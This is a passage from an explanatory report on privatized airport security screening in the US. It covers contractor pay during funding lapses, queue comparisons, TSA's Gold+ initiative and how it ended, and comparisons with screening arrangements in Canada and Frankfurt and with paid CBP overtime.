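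Federal and private screeners are paid from the same budget line, which Congress has to fill every year, but TSA had committed the contractors' share before the lapse began. The Atlanta City Council overlooked this when it voted to study private screening. Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening* quotes the council's resolution, which contrasted private payrolls under existing federal contracts with payrolls that depend on "direct annual appropriations", although those contracts also depend on appropriations, made earlier.

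Other companies had to use their own money. Nat Carmack of BOS Security, which screens passengers at Tupelo, Mississippi, told CNN that his company covers the payroll until the government reopens and processes its invoices. "As a small business, it's a burden," he said (Skores, *20 US airports don't have TSA*). A spokeswoman for VMD, the contractor at Kansas City, said it relied on both obligated contract funds and access to credit (Fodor's, *The Controversial Fix That Could Change Airport Security Forever*).

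VMD's parent company, Xcelerate, was less careful in its marketing. *Myth Busting The Screening Partnership Program (SPP)* (2026) calls it a myth that the program is subject to government shutdowns, on the ground that the screeners are private employees. But a private employer still needs money to pay them, and VMD's own account shows that it could not count on TSA to provide all of it on time.

Some staff at privately screened airports also worked without pay. In autumn 2025, the few TSA leaders and inspectors at San Francisco's airport went unpaid, according to the news aggregator Briefly, which drew on the local site SFGATE. They supervise and audit the contractor, so a lapse can weaken oversight even where every screener is at work. McNeill had also warned in February that a lapse would delay new screening equipment, which privately screened airports get from TSA.

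### How long could a company keep paying?

The longest funding lapse that private screening has faced so far lasted 76 days. How much longer a company could keep operating depends first on how much money TSA has already obligated, and then on how much the company can borrow.

VMD's winning offer to replace Covenant at San Francisco was $803 million, according to Michigan Public's *Why do some U.S. airports have private security, but others use TSA* (2026). If that covers five years, the work costs about $440,000 a day, and a company that had to advance all of it for 76 days would be owed about $33 million by the end. Borrowing the money at 8 percent a year would cost only about $280,000, because the debt would build up gradually and last a short time. Finding a lender willing to advance $33 million with no repayment date would be harder than paying the interest. At the western Montana airports,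 whose 2014 contract was worth about $5.7 million a year, the same lapse would have required an advance of about $1.2 million.

Because the contracts run in one-year options, a lapse that began just before a renewal could leave a contractor with no obligated money. TSA could probably still order the work under the same exception that keeps federal screeners working, but it could not pay the contractor until Congress acted.

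The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, came close to this in the spring. Its vice commandant, Admiral Thomas Allan, said in testimony published with McNeill's that it could not pay its contractors and vendors. A new contract period for guarding its bases was due to start on 1 April, and he feared no company would commit to the work without funding. He also expected utilities to cut off power and suppliers to refuse to supply fuel if the lapse went on.

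A contract delays the effect of a funding lapse but does not remove a company's dependence on Congress. The delay was long enough for private screeners in 2025 and 2026, but not for the Coast Guard's vendors, who also had contracts under the same department during the same lapse.

### Queues at private and federal airports

| Airport | Screeners | Reported waits, March 2026 | Who gave the figure |
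|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Private | Average under 10 minutes over 30 days | Airport |
| Kansas City | Private | Longest lines 20 to 25 minutes | Airport |
| Houston Hobby | Federal | Over three hours at times on 8 March | News report |
| Atlanta | Federal | Peak of one hour on 8 March, over two hours later in the month | News reports |

*As TSA agents miss another paycheck, what's happening at airports with private security* (Chang and Rose, 2026) gives the San Francisco figure, and *Spring break travel* (O'Shea Becker, 2026) gives the Kansas City one. Bloomberg Government's *US Airport Lines Worsen as TSA Agents Miss Their First Full Pay* (2026) reported the waits on 8 March, and Skores reported the later wait at Atlanta. VMD claimed lines of under three minutes at its airports, but it did so in a social media advertisement.

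News reports often compare San Francisco's average wait with the worst waits elsewhere, which exaggerates the difference. Kansas City and Houston Hobby are a fairer comparison because they are broadly similar in size and the March figures for both are longest waits. Hobby's longest wait that month was at least seven times Kansas City's. An undated ranking in Travel Bulletin's *TSA Wait Times at 50 U.S. Airports, Ranked From Worst to Best* put their normal average waits at 4.2 minutes for Kansas City and 4.1 for Hobby. The ranking is not a strong source, but it suggests that Kansas City was not simply a quicker airport to begin with. San Francisco came fifth-best in the same ranking, so some of its good record in March was normal.

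Hobby was one of the worst-hit airports in the country, though, and reporters wrote about the airports with the longest lines. When Yamat's article appeared on 11 March, severe disruption was not yet widespread. With national absences at 11 percent, many federal airports probably had enough staff to cope. A proper comparison would use all 20 private airports and a sample of federal ones chosen before the lapse.

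Local labor markets could also explain part of the difference, since unpaid screeners can leave more easily where other jobs are plentiful. Oakland and San Jose offer a partial check because they have federal screeners and draw on much the same workforce as San Francisco. *Privatize TSA* (Campbell 2026) reports long lines at both airports on 12 March. They provide better evidence than Houston or Atlanta, although the report does not give measured waits.

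Most privately screened airports are too small to have had long queues anyway, but small federally screened airports were still at risk of closing. McNeill told the March hearing that TSA might have to close airports with only one or two lanes, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' *Hearing Report* (2026). In April she said that absences disproportionately affected smaller airports. At an airport with ten screeners on a shift, losing four could mean closing the only lane.

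Steady pay is still the best explanation for the difference, because procedures and equipment are the same and the lines grew after federal pay stopped. But Skores reported only that private companies avoided large-scale absences and gave no rate, so the size of the attendance gap is less certain than that of the pay gap. The lapses may also have helped companies recruit. Michigan Public met about ten trainees at Kansas City in June, and four had moved there for the job, partly for the promise of stability.

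### Could Congress pay federal screeners during a lapse?

Federal air marshals and customs officers at airports were paid through all the lapses of the fiscal year, AAAE reported, with money from the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. In each case, whether workers were paid depended on whether money was available when the lapse began or someone was willing to advance it.

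| Group | Employer | Source of pay in the spring lapse | Paid on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal screeners | TSA | None until the president's order | No |
| Air marshals and customs officers | DHS | Money from the 2025 law | Yes |
| Private screeners | Companies | Obligated contract funds, company money and credit | Yes |
| Coast Guard vendors | Companies | None from the Coast Guard | No |

Congress could therefore protect federal screeners without changing their employer. In October 2025 the Senate voted 54 to 45 to advance Senator Ron Johnson's Shutdown Fairness Act, which would have paid federal employees who had to work through a lapse, but the bill needed 60. In March 2026 airlines, airport executives and the travel industry asked Congress to pass a law that would keep paying aviation workers whatever happened to the budget, according to Yamat.

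Another possible source is the security fee, now $5.60 for a one-way trip. Since 2013 Congress has used part of it to reduce the federal deficit, WFTV reported, and for fiscal year 2027 that part was expected to be $1.68 billion. TSA's late pay came to nearly $1 billion over about 87 days, or roughly $11 million a day, so the diverted money could cover about 150 days of pay, almost twice the length of the spring lapse.

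Andrew Garbarino of New York, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, supports a bipartisan bill to let TSA keep the whole fee, according to Government Executive's *TSA workforce, aviation leaders challenge Trump push to expand privatized airport screening* (2026). He presented it mainly as a way to fund better screening technology. The bill would protect screeners' pay during a funding lapse only if Congress also let TSA spend the fees without a yearly appropriation. The diversion of part of the fee is due to end on 1 October 2027 anyway, according to *TSA Modernization* (Sununu, 2026), testimony from the airlines' trade association.

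A guarantee of pay during a lapse would cover every federal screener at once, while private screening protects only the airports that have it. But paying screeners through a lapse also removes a reason to end it. Roll Call suggested that the president's order may have relieved some of the urgency in Congress, and the same could happen if many more airports had contractors. The administration's plan for small airports would add $477 million a year. If TSA had not obligated that money when another 76-day lapse began, companies would have to find about $99 million to get through it. Small firms like BOS Security, which already found Tupelo's payroll a burden, would be asking their banks for credit at the same time.

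## Why have only about 20 airports joined, and what became of the plans to expand?

Since November 2004, any of the country's more than 400 commercial airports has been free to apply for private screeners. Twenty now have them, or under 5 percent. TSA's resistance explains part of the low number, especially in 2011. But by 2026 TSA's leaders were promoting private screening, and two long funding lapses had just given airports their strongest reason yet to switch. Even so, only three airports signed up for TSA's new program that summer, and two of them had backed away by mid-September.

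### Who joined and who left

| When | Airports with private screeners | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004 | 5 | The pilot |
| January 2011 | 16 | Sioux Falls, Sonoma County in California, Key West, Roswell in New Mexico and seven small Montana airports had joined |
| November 2015 | 21 | Four airports in western Montana and three in Florida had joined, and two small Montana airports had left |
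| 2024 | 22 | TSA fact sheet |
| 2026 | 20 | Bozeman and Jackson Hole had gone back to federal screeners in 2023 |

The 2024 figure may have been slightly out of date. If TSA was still counting Bozeman and Jackson Hole, removing them gives the 2026 count of 20. Either way, the program has barely grown since 2015, and Great Falls is one of the few airports to have joined.

Most participating airports are small, and some joined because TSA was short of staff there and suggested it. So the agency was not always hostile to the program, at least when a contractor could solve a hiring problem.

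Some airports left the program because airlines stopped flying there. GAO counted three such departures by late 2012, and the two small Montana airports probably left later for the same reason. Bozeman and Jackson Hole still had plenty of passengers when they returned to federal screening. They may have switched partly because TSA raised its own screeners' pay in July 2023, which made it harder for contractors to compete for staff.

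### The freeze of 2011

In January 2011 TSA's head, John Pistole, announced that he would not expand the program beyond its 16 airports unless he saw a "clear and substantial advantage." TSA asked airports to show such an advantage in their applications, then turned down every airport that tried.

GAO's 2012 report gives the number of refusals as five in one place and six in another. Six is the better figure for the full year, because GAO uses it when tracing what the refused airports did next. Five is probably an earlier count, and John Mica, the House chairman who attacked the decision, also used it.

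Until February 2012, an airport had to persuade TSA that private screening would be better. Congress then required TSA to approve an application unless it found that the change would do harm, and TSA removed the question about a "clear and substantial advantage" from its application form.

The new law helped, but it did not bring in many applications. GAO reported that 29 airports had applied in the eight years to late 2012. TSA had approved 25 of them, of which 16 had private screeners, six were waiting for a contractor and three had lost their airline service. If TSA had accepted every application immediately and no airport had left, the program would still have had only 29 members, or about 7 percent of commercial airports. Some airports may not have applied because they expected a refusal, so 29 probably understates the interest, but TSA had usually approved applications in the six years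 before the freeze.

Slow procurement also held the program back. Glacier Park waited more than two years between approval and its first private screeners, and the Kansas City lawsuits were unlikely to encourage other airports to apply. Congress shortened the timetable in 2018, but the number of airports did not rise.

### What an airport gains and loses

An airport saves no money by switching to private screening, because the federal government pays either way. If a contractor does the work for 11 percent less, the government keeps the saving. The airport can gain better service, quicker hiring, more flexible shifts and some protection against a funding lapse, but it gives up a workforce it knows and risks a difficult handover.

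Officials at Atlanta's airport, the busiest in the country, studied private screening in 2026 at the city council's request and recommended keeping federal screeners. CBS News' *Atlanta airport officials recommend keeping TSA screeners after privatization study* reports that they found no difference in cost for the airport or its passengers, and no chronic problem with screening quality, equipment or scheduling that would justify a change. About 1,300 TSA employees work there, and no airport with Atlanta's traffic has ever used private screeners, so the officials had no comparable switch to learn from.

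The officials also doubted that the program would protect the airport from funding lapses, the concern that had prompted much of the interest in it. The employees who process invoices were not at work, so TSA had not been reimbursing the companies, and nobody could tell the airport how long a contractor would keep working in a longer lapse. The officials preferred a federal law that would guarantee pay for TSA employees. Byron Amos, the council member who had asked for the study, accepted the recommendation.

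Atlanta's reasoning is convincing for an airport that has no serious complaint about its federal screeners, but less so for the small airports that TSA cannot staff properly, which are the ones that have tended to join.

An airport that switches to private screening may also have to change contractors later, because TSA has to put the contract out to tender again every few years. San Francisco has had private screeners since 2002, all employed by Covenant. On 1 December 2026 a rival, VMD, takes over under a five-year contract. Covenant challenged TSA's choice, and GAO, which rules on such protests, rejected the challenge in February 2026, according to AviationPros' *SFO to Transition Security Screening Contract to VMD Corp*. Covenant has given notice to all 1,279 of its employees there.

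VMD wants to keep most of the screeners, and the airport requires a new contractor to retain its predecessor's staff for a 90-day trial. The screeners are still nervous about changing employers, which federal screeners do not have to do each time a contract ends. In SFGATE's *TSA Terminates Contractor at SFO After 24 Years*, Joe Grandov, who has worked for Covenant for over 13 years, compared the two companies to parents in "an angry divorce" and said Covenant was "pretty much not helping".

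Transaction-cost economics, which Ronald Coase began and Oliver Williamson developed, is a theory of when an organization should do a job itself and when it should hire someone else. It compares the price of a service with the cost of contracting for it, which includes finding a supplier, writing the terms, checking the work and replacing a supplier that fails. Those costs are highest when quality is hard to measure, when needs change unpredictably, and when the buyer or the supplier has invested in something that is of little use elsewhere. Turtz and Ramos apply this theory to the SPP in *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program*, the 2026 study cited earlier on screeners' back pay.

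Airport screening does badly on all of these. Detection is hard to measure, as two decades of inconclusive comparisons show. The threat can change suddenly. A company's screeners are trained in procedures that only TSA uses, and TSA cannot quickly find another company with trained staff at the same airport, as it learned in western Montana and at Kansas City.

TSA keeps these costs down by writing the procedures, owning the machines and posting its own supervisors at the checkpoint. This makes a contractor easier to check and replace, but it also leaves the contractor few ways to do the job better, which is one reason an airport may see little point in having one.

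The airport is not a party to the contract, which makes its position more unusual than the theory usually assumes. If a contractor performs badly, passengers blame the airport, but only TSA can enforce the terms. The airport's only real recourse is to ask for federal screeners back, as Bozeman did.

### The companies, the union and Congress

The screening companies have the simplest interest in expansion, since every airport that joins is a new contract to bid for. But the market is small, and few of the contracts are large. From December, VMD will hold those at both San Francisco and Kansas City, the two biggest airports in the program. If Tampa or Atlanta had joined, its contract would have been among the largest.

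TSA's position has depended on who was in charge. Pistole stopped the program from growing in 2011. Ha Nguyen McNeill, the acting head in early 2026, tried to make it many times larger. David Cummins, whom the Senate confirmed that summer, called for more private screening at his confirmation hearing. He was previously a senior vice president at the North American arm of Serco, a British company that runs public services under contract.

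The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union that represents federal screeners, opposes private screening at every airport. AP's *House committee discusses modernizing the TSA* (2026) reported that AFGE president Everett Kelley told the House Homeland Security Committee in May that he was "totally against the privatization of any airport" and asked, "You don't contract out the CIA, do you?" Flight attendants have joined the campaign, demonstrating with screeners in Chicago on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks. In Labor Notes' *‘Don’t Privatize Airport Security’ Say Screeners and Flight Attendants on 9/11 Anniversary* (2026), Sara Nelson, the president of the Association of Flight Attendants, who lost friends in the attacks, called the administration's plans a danger to the public and to her union's 55,000 members.

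Defenders of the program reply that nobody is proposing to bring back the system of 2001. Airlines no longer choose the companies, TSA writes the procedures, and contractors must match federal pay. Defenders can also point to San Francisco, which has had private screeners for as long as TSA has existed. This answers the historical argument fairly well. Kelley credits the present system with keeping the flying public safe for nearly 25 years, but private screeners have been part of that system from the start. The CIA comparison does not help him much either, because the CIA uses contractors.

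The union has a better argument about what happens during a switch. A federal screener in Des Moines, one of the airports that planned to change over in 2026, told Federal News Network anonymously that it takes years to get good at the job and that experienced colleagues were already retiring or leaving. The screener did not necessarily want to work "where it's mostly trainees".

The handover in western Montana supports this worry, since only half of the federal screeners there accepted the contractor's offer. Tampa has about 800 TSA workers. If half of them left, a contractor would have to recruit about 400 people, compared with 80 if nine in ten stayed. Most of the recruits would be new to the job, though some might come from other airports. None of the published studies measured how well screeners performed in the months around a handover, when the union's case would be strongest.

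AFGE also has its own interest in opposing private screening, because screeners who move to a contractor leave the federal workforce it represents. At San Francisco, a different union, the Service Employees International Union, represents many of the screeners. AFGE is already fighting to keep its contract with TSA, and a Republican subcommittee chairman said in June that the contract remained in force only because of a court injunction. This interest does not make AFGE's security argument wrong, but the union would probably oppose private screening even if the security evidence were reassuring.

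Congress usually splits along party lines on private screening, with Republicans such as Mica in favor and Democrats such as Correa against. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, teased the Democrats at the May hearing by saying that "the very conservative cities of San Francisco, Seattle and Atlanta" used private screeners. He was wrong about Seattle and Atlanta, which have federal screeners. The split did not follow party lines when the administration tried to make private screening compulsory.

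### The plan to require small airports to join

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed requiring every airport in risk categories III and IV to use private screeners. McNeill defended the idea before a House appropriations subcommittee on 16 April 2026, arguing that private screening would protect small airports from future funding lapses. She said the requirement would cover 254 airports, according to *Administration Officials Discuss DHS Shutdown and FY27 Budget Request at House Hearing* (2026), a report by AAAE, the airport executives' association. The administration also expected to save about $52 million.

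The plan would have expanded private screening from under 5 percent of commercial airports to more than half, though the airports it covered handle few of the country's passengers. AP named Oxnard in California, Ocala in Florida, Tuscaloosa in Alabama and Gary in Indiana as examples.

The contracts would have been small. AP reported that the budget proposed $477.3 million for the companies and would cut more than 4,500 TSA positions. Across 250 airports, that averages about $1.9 million a year and 18 federal jobs per airport. AP's job figure is about half of the 9,439 that Reason reported, possibly because Reason's number includes cuts elsewhere in TSA. If AP's figure is correct for this plan, relocation payments to half of the screeners would cost about $23 million instead of $47 million.

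The plan was supposed to help small airports, but they fought it. An airport with 18 screening jobs that loses half its staff in a handover has to find nine new screeners in a small town. TSA had filled such gaps in Montana with its own people, but it could hardly have done that at 250 airports at once with 4,500 fewer employees. A compulsory program would also have stopped small airports from asking for federal screeners back, which was their protection against a bad contractor.

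The airlines agreed with them. At the May hearing, Airlines for America head Christopher Sununu, Dallas Fort Worth airport chief executive Chris McLaughlin and Kelley all said that airports should decide for themselves. Kelley's support for choice was presumably tactical, since he opposed private screening at any airport. But with the airlines' trade group, a large airport and the union all favoring choice, the plan had few supporters outside the administration and the companies.

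The House Appropriations Committee left the requirement out of its funding bill. AAAE's *Key Airport Priorities Included in House DHS Subcommittee FY27 Funding Recommendations* (2026) reported on 4 June that smaller airports and the association had "fiercely advocated" for the program to remain optional. The full committee approved the bill on 11 June by 34 votes to 27, on party lines. Republicans on the committee thus dropped their own president's plan, presumably because many of them have small airports in their districts.

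The House Appropriations Committee remained open to private screening in general. Its report on the FY27 DHS appropriations bill directs TSA to look for savings across the agency and to consider "increasing the use of private sector security screening", according to AAAE's *House FY27 DHS Appropriations Report Released; More Good News for Airports* (2026). TSA must also consider technology that needs fewer staff and having private companies reimburse it for its screeners. The review can lead to new proposals, but it cannot force an airport to switch.

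The committee sent the bill, *H. R. 9310* (2026), to the full House on 12 June. At that point the airport executives thought it unclear whether the House would ever vote on it, and the Senate committee had not started on its own version. Even if neither chamber acts, small airports can still choose whether to apply, because section 44920 leaves that decision to them.

### TSA Gold+

While Congress was considering the mandate, TSA tried to attract larger airports with a better offer. In a memo of 14 May, it let contractors buy and maintain screening equipment, which until then only the government had done. Under the new arrangement, which TSA called TSA Gold+, a single company would supply both the screeners and the machines, still under TSA's oversight.

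The program had two selling points. Screeners would be paid during a funding lapse, as they already were under the SPP, and airports would get newer machines sooner, at no cost, because a company could buy them without going through federal procurement. McNeill had told Congress in April that TSA was working on incentives "to drive greater capital into checkpoints and checked baggage screening".

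By 23 July three airports had signed on: Tampa, Charleston in South Carolina and Des Moines in Iowa, according to CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative*. All are much larger than the airports the mandate would have covered. TSA had approached Tampa, whose managers said they wanted to change mainly because of the funding lapses. *Gold+ bid aims to shield Charleston International Airport* (2026), from the local radio station WTMA, shows that Charleston also wanted protection from funding lapses. Tampa's 800 or so screeners would have to join the contractor, take early retirement if they qualified, or look for a TSA job at another airport. The switch was due on 31 May, presumably of 2027.

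Signing on meant rather little. Tampa later explained that it had opted in to learn the program's terms, including the legal and financial ones. Keith Jeffries, a vice president at the contractor K2 Security Screening Group and formerly TSA's security director at Los Angeles, attended industry meetings about Gold+. He told Federal News Network that for every answer "there must have been 20 more questions". He thought TSA meant well but did not know the answers itself.

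One of the harder questions was who would bear the risk of owning the machines. Under the SPP the government owns them, so a new contractor can start work with the equipment its predecessor used. VMD needs to bring little more than staff and uniforms to San Francisco. Changing contractors would be more complicated if the contractor owned the machines.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company installs $10 million of scanners that last ten years, under a contract that can run for five. If it spreads the cost evenly over the machines' life, it will have recovered only half when the contract ends. Recovering the other $5 million would depend on winning the next contract or selling the scanners to the company that does. A cautious company would therefore charge TSA $2 million a year instead of $1 million, to recover the full cost before the contract ends. TSA could avoid the higher price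 by signing a ten-year contract, which would tie it to the company for longer, or by promising to buy the machines, which would shift the risk to TSA. Any version of Gold+ would have had to deal with this problem. "No cost to airports" meant that the federal government would pay for the machines through the contract price.

Congress was also already funding new machines through regular appropriations. The House committee's bill included about $226 million for computed tomography scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image of a carry-on bag. An airport that mainly wanted better equipment could wait for its share and keep its federal screeners.

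### Tampa withdraws and TSA drops the plan

TSA closed the bidding for Gold+ on 31 July and planned to award contracts by September. Early in August AFGE sued in federal court for records on how and why TSA created the program. WUSF's *Tampa International Airport reverses course, decides not to privatize security screening* (2026) reports that the union rejected the argument that funding lapses made private screening necessary, and pointed to a bill that would fund screeners' pay years in advance.

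Cummins then took over as administrator in August, and McNeill, who had promoted Gold+, prepared to leave. On 24 August TSA (2026) announced its "Horizon 25" strategy, named for the agency's coming 25th anniversary. In the announcement's only sentence on private screening, TSA promised that an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program would replace TSA Gold+.

Tampa announced the same day that it would keep its federal screeners. It gave no specific reason, and Michael Stephens, the airport's chief executive, praised both the program and the local TSA staff. Because the two announcements came on the same Monday, it is hard to tell whether Tampa rejected Gold+ or withdrew from a program it knew was ending. In a message to Tampa's screeners that morning, TSA managers acknowledged that the previous month or so had been "an uncertain time" for them.

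TSA has not explained why it dropped Gold+. AFGE and many screeners opposed the plan, its terms were vague, and its largest recruit was leaving. But Cummins had called for expanding the SPP at his confirmation hearing in June and had not mentioned Gold+, so he may never have wanted it. A former DHS official told Federal News Network that TSA had put a lot of energy into Gold+ and then, in effect, said "never mind".

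Charleston took a few weeks longer to drop its plan. In July the airport's leaders had been seeking to privatize screening. On 16 September union members rallied at the airport, still warning that Gold+ could threaten their pay, benefits and job security, according to WTMA's *Union warns TSA Gold Plus plan could threaten pay* (2026). The next day the airport's leaders said they had no plans to privatize screening. Des Moines had announced no decision when TSA dropped the program.

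It is still unclear what the "evolved" program will contain. *TSA's Plan to Privatize Security Was Quietly Canceled*, an article in the travel magazine Afar, noted in late September that TSA had not explained whether contractors could take on any of the equipment work planned for Gold+. Jeffries expects Cummins to bring back some of the Gold+ ideas, such as pairing private screeners with new technology, under the older program's name. If he does, TSA will have to settle who owns the machines when a contract ends. It will also have to offer large airports more than the existing program does, because Atlanta considered that program after DHS's longest funding lapse to that point and still decided to keep its federal screeners.

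## How else can paying for security and providing it be divided?

Under the SPP, the government pays for screening and a company supplies the screeners. Canada, Germany and another agency in TSA's department divide these two jobs differently.

Passengers usually end up paying part of the cost through a charge on their tickets. In the table below, "payer" therefore means whoever must first cover any increase in cost.

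| | Government supplies the staff | A company supplies the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays | Ordinary TSA screening | The SPP; airport screening in Canada |
| The protected business pays | Extra customs officers under the Reimbursable Services Program | Frankfurt airport since 2023 |

American airlines' checkpoints before 2001 belong in the same cell as Frankfurt, and so does an AI developer that pays for its own security staff. Congress abolished the American system, while the German government chose Frankfurt's, so knowing who pays and who supplies the staff is not enough to tell whether an arrangement works.

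### Canada: companies at every airport

The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (CATSA) is a state-owned corporation set up in April 2002 to screen passengers and their bags. It hires companies to do the screening at all 89 airports it covers. In the year to March 2025, those companies supplied more than 9,000 screening staff, while CATSA itself had 539 employees for oversight, training and support. TSA could send its own screeners to Montana when a contractor ran short, but CATSA has no such reserve.

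CATSA pays the companies an all-inclusive rate for each hour of screening, plus a performance payment for following the contract and meeting targets. According to CATSA (2025), payments to contractors made up about 82 percent of its expenses before depreciation, or about C$826 million. Because it pays by the hour, CATSA bears the cost of the extra hours needed when traffic grows, whereas TSA's fixed prices put that risk on the company. CATSA's screening costs rose by C$61.4 million that year, or 7.9 percent. Extra hours accounted for C$38.4 million of the increase and higher hourly rates for C$18.6 million. Passenger numbers rose by only 3.9 percent, and part of the extra money paid for shorter queues.

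Air travelers in Canada pay a security charge that goes to the federal treasury, and Parliament approves CATSA's budget separately. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reported, citing records tabled in the House of Commons, that the charge raised C$1.498 billion in 2025, while the government spent C$1.13 billion on security. Yet CATSA depended on yearly top-ups until 2023, when the government promised it a net C$1.75 billion over three years. That money was due to end after fiscal year 2025/26, and CATSA planned to ask for long-term funding again.

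Canadian travelers faced long queues in the spring and summer of 2022. CATSA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) attributes them to a surge of passengers after the government lifted its COVID-19 restrictions, at a time when workers were hard to find. The queues have since shortened. In 2024/25, 97 percent of passengers waited less than 15 minutes, and CATSA (2026) reports 96 percent for the following year. Before the pandemic, the figure was steady at 85 percent for four years, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

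This improvement is weak evidence about private screening, because companies supplied the screeners before, during and after the queues. More money and lighter traffic probably both helped. CATSA (2024) forecast 78.8 million passengers for 2025/26, and 70.3 million came. The queue figures also don't measure how often screeners find a weapon.

### Frankfurt: the airport takes over from the police

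European Union law sets common standards for screening, including what staff must learn and what the machines must detect, but lets each member state decide who does the work and how to share the cost. In many European countries the airport operator screens passengers itself or hires a company, and recovers the cost through charges on the airlines. British airports do much the same under the UK's own version of the rules.

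Germany treats passenger screening as a task of the state. At most large airports, the Federal Police were responsible for it. They hired private companies for much of the work and charged the airlines a fee per passenger. In May 2021 the Federal Ministry of the Interior agreed to hand the organization and funding of screening at Frankfurt to Fraport, the company that runs the airport. According to the ministry's *Responsibility for aviation security checks at Frankfurt airport to be transferred* (2021), this would free the police from administrative work. Under the agreement, Fraport also buys the equipment and calculates the fee, and the screeners' pay must follow collective wage agreements.

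Fraport took over from the police as the screening companies' customer on 1 January 2023 and hired three companies. The police kept overall responsibility for security. According to Fraport (2023), they still supervise the checks, certify the screeners, approve new checkpoints and provide armed guards.

Fraport promised shorter waits, mainly from computed tomography scanners and new lane designs. The airline group Lufthansa also wanted airports to buy the machines. Lufthansa Group (2023) wrote that the new division of tasks at Frankfurt offered "huge opportunities" to bring in modern technology quickly.

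By November 2024, Frankfurt had 42 of the scanners, while five police-run airports had 20 between them and the rest had none, according to the Bundestag paper *Höchste Sicherheit des zivilen deutschen Luftverkehrs zu international wettbewerbsfähigen Kosten* (2024), the government's answers to questions from opposition members of parliament. International Airport Review's *Frankfurt becomes world's first airport to regularly use walk-through security scanners* puts Fraport's spending on the checkpoints at about €22 million.

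But Frankfurt is Germany's largest airport, and the police had already tested the technology there before Fraport took over. Berlin's airport operator took over screening in January 2024 and had eight scanners by that November, while Düsseldorf, where the police ran screening, had seven. Operator control may have sped up the purchases at Frankfurt, but Berlin was not clearly ahead in its first year.

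The opposition also asked how the change had affected security and efficiency at Frankfurt and Berlin. The government replied that its evaluation had mainly found that security was assured and that the airports charged lawful fees in line with those of the police. It gave no figures and had no information on whether passengers or screeners were satisfied.

The fees themselves are public. A ministry notice reposted as FCC Aviation's *Luftsicherheitsgebühr* (2025) lists them by airport.

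| Airport | Who sets the fee | June to December 2025 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Airport operator | €11.86 | €10.90 |
| Berlin | Airport operator | €9.37 | €8.98 |
| Cologne/Bonn | Airport operator | €14.00 | €9.90 |
| Düsseldorf | Federal Police | €10.45 | €10.73 |
| Hamburg | Federal Police | €7.86 | €8.09 |
| Stuttgart | Federal Police | €13.70 | €14.29 |
| Dortmund | State authority | €8.82 | €6.82 |

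The fee fell at all three airports where the operator sets it. At the nine police-run airports, it rose by 3 to 6 percent or stayed at the legal maximum of €15. This is the best evidence so far that the Frankfurt model saves money, but it covers only one year-to-year change. Dortmund's fee fell by 23 percent without a handover to the operator, which suggests that traffic or a new contract can change a fee as much as a handover can.

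Germany also had long queues in the summer of 2022, in the same months as Canada, although it paid for screening differently. The government blamed a staff shortage after the pandemic, even though it had paid to keep the screening companies from laying people off. It brought in extra companies at the worst spots, used contract penalties and lent police officers to the checkpoints. The officers worked only about 1,620 hours across five airports that year, roughly what one full-time employee works. The most likely cause of the queues in both countries is that companies could not rehire as fast as passengers came back. Both countries relied on company staff, so the episode does not show whether government screeners would have coped better.

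### Businesses that pay for federal officers

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which like TSA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, inspects people and goods entering the country. Its officers work set hours at each port of entry, and a business that needs them at other times may not be able to get them. Since 2013, the Reimbursable Services Program has let airports, port authorities and companies pay for extra service, mostly the officers' overtime. The officers remain federal employees doing the same inspections under CBP's direction, and the customer has no say in their decisions.

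GAO's *U.S. Ports of Entry* (2026) reports that CBP had selected 639 applications by December 2025, 241 of them since October 2023. Each selected applicant signs a binding agreement, then a non-binding memorandum about how the service will work at a particular place. There were 798 memorandums, 659 of them for airports. In the latest round, Teterboro in New Jersey, which serves private and business jets, had the most agreements, with 39. San Francisco had 11, so businesses can pay the government to inspect arriving passengers at an airport where the government pays a company to screen departing ones.

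These payments are small next to the cost of airport screening but have grown quickly. Customers paid $7.0 million for 60,279 hours of overtime in 2014 and $51.0 million for 284,385 hours in 2025, about as many hours as 137 full-time officers would work in a year. Over the whole period, customers paid $302.9 million.

By law, the agreements may not "unduly and permanently impact" the services that Congress or ordinary fees already fund. Without that rule, paying customers could draw officers away from everyone else. GAO's figures show how many hours customers bought, but not whether anyone else waited longer or what the hours achieved. Cargo inspections during paid hours fell from about 379,000 in 2024 to 54,000 in 2025, while the hours rose 19 percent. GAO gives no reason for the drop.

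A second program lets businesses and local governments donate property, equipment or money for building work. CBP had 70 such partnerships by the end of 2025, and its officials valued the donations since 2015 at $277.3 million. The gifts ranged from new truck lanes at the Mexican border to suitcases for training dogs. CBP may not use donated money to pay inspection officers, so a business that wants more officers has to buy hours through the first program.

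### How the arrangements compare

| | Who sets the standard | Who tests the work | Who bears rising costs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TSA screening | TSA | TSA and federal auditors | Federal budget | Airport, by applying for private screeners |
| SPP | TSA | TSA and federal auditors | Company until its contract changes or ends, then TSA | TSA, or the airport by asking for federal screeners |
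| Canada | Federal government | CATSA, which also hires the companies | Federal budget | CATSA can change companies; leaving the system would take a new law |
| Frankfurt | EU and German government | Federal Police | Airlines and passengers, up to a legal cap | Fraport can change companies; the handover itself is an agreement with the ministry |
| Reimbursable Services Program | CBP | CBP | The customer | The customer, by no longer asking for hours |

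The government sets the standard in every row, even where a business pays, but testing arrangements differ more. TSA and CATSA test companies they chose themselves, so a failed test also reflects badly on their choice. At Frankfurt, the police test companies that Fraport chose, so they have less reason to overlook a failure. That is a plausible advantage of the German arrangement, but none of these systems publishes detection rates that would show whether one way of dividing the work finds more weapons than another.

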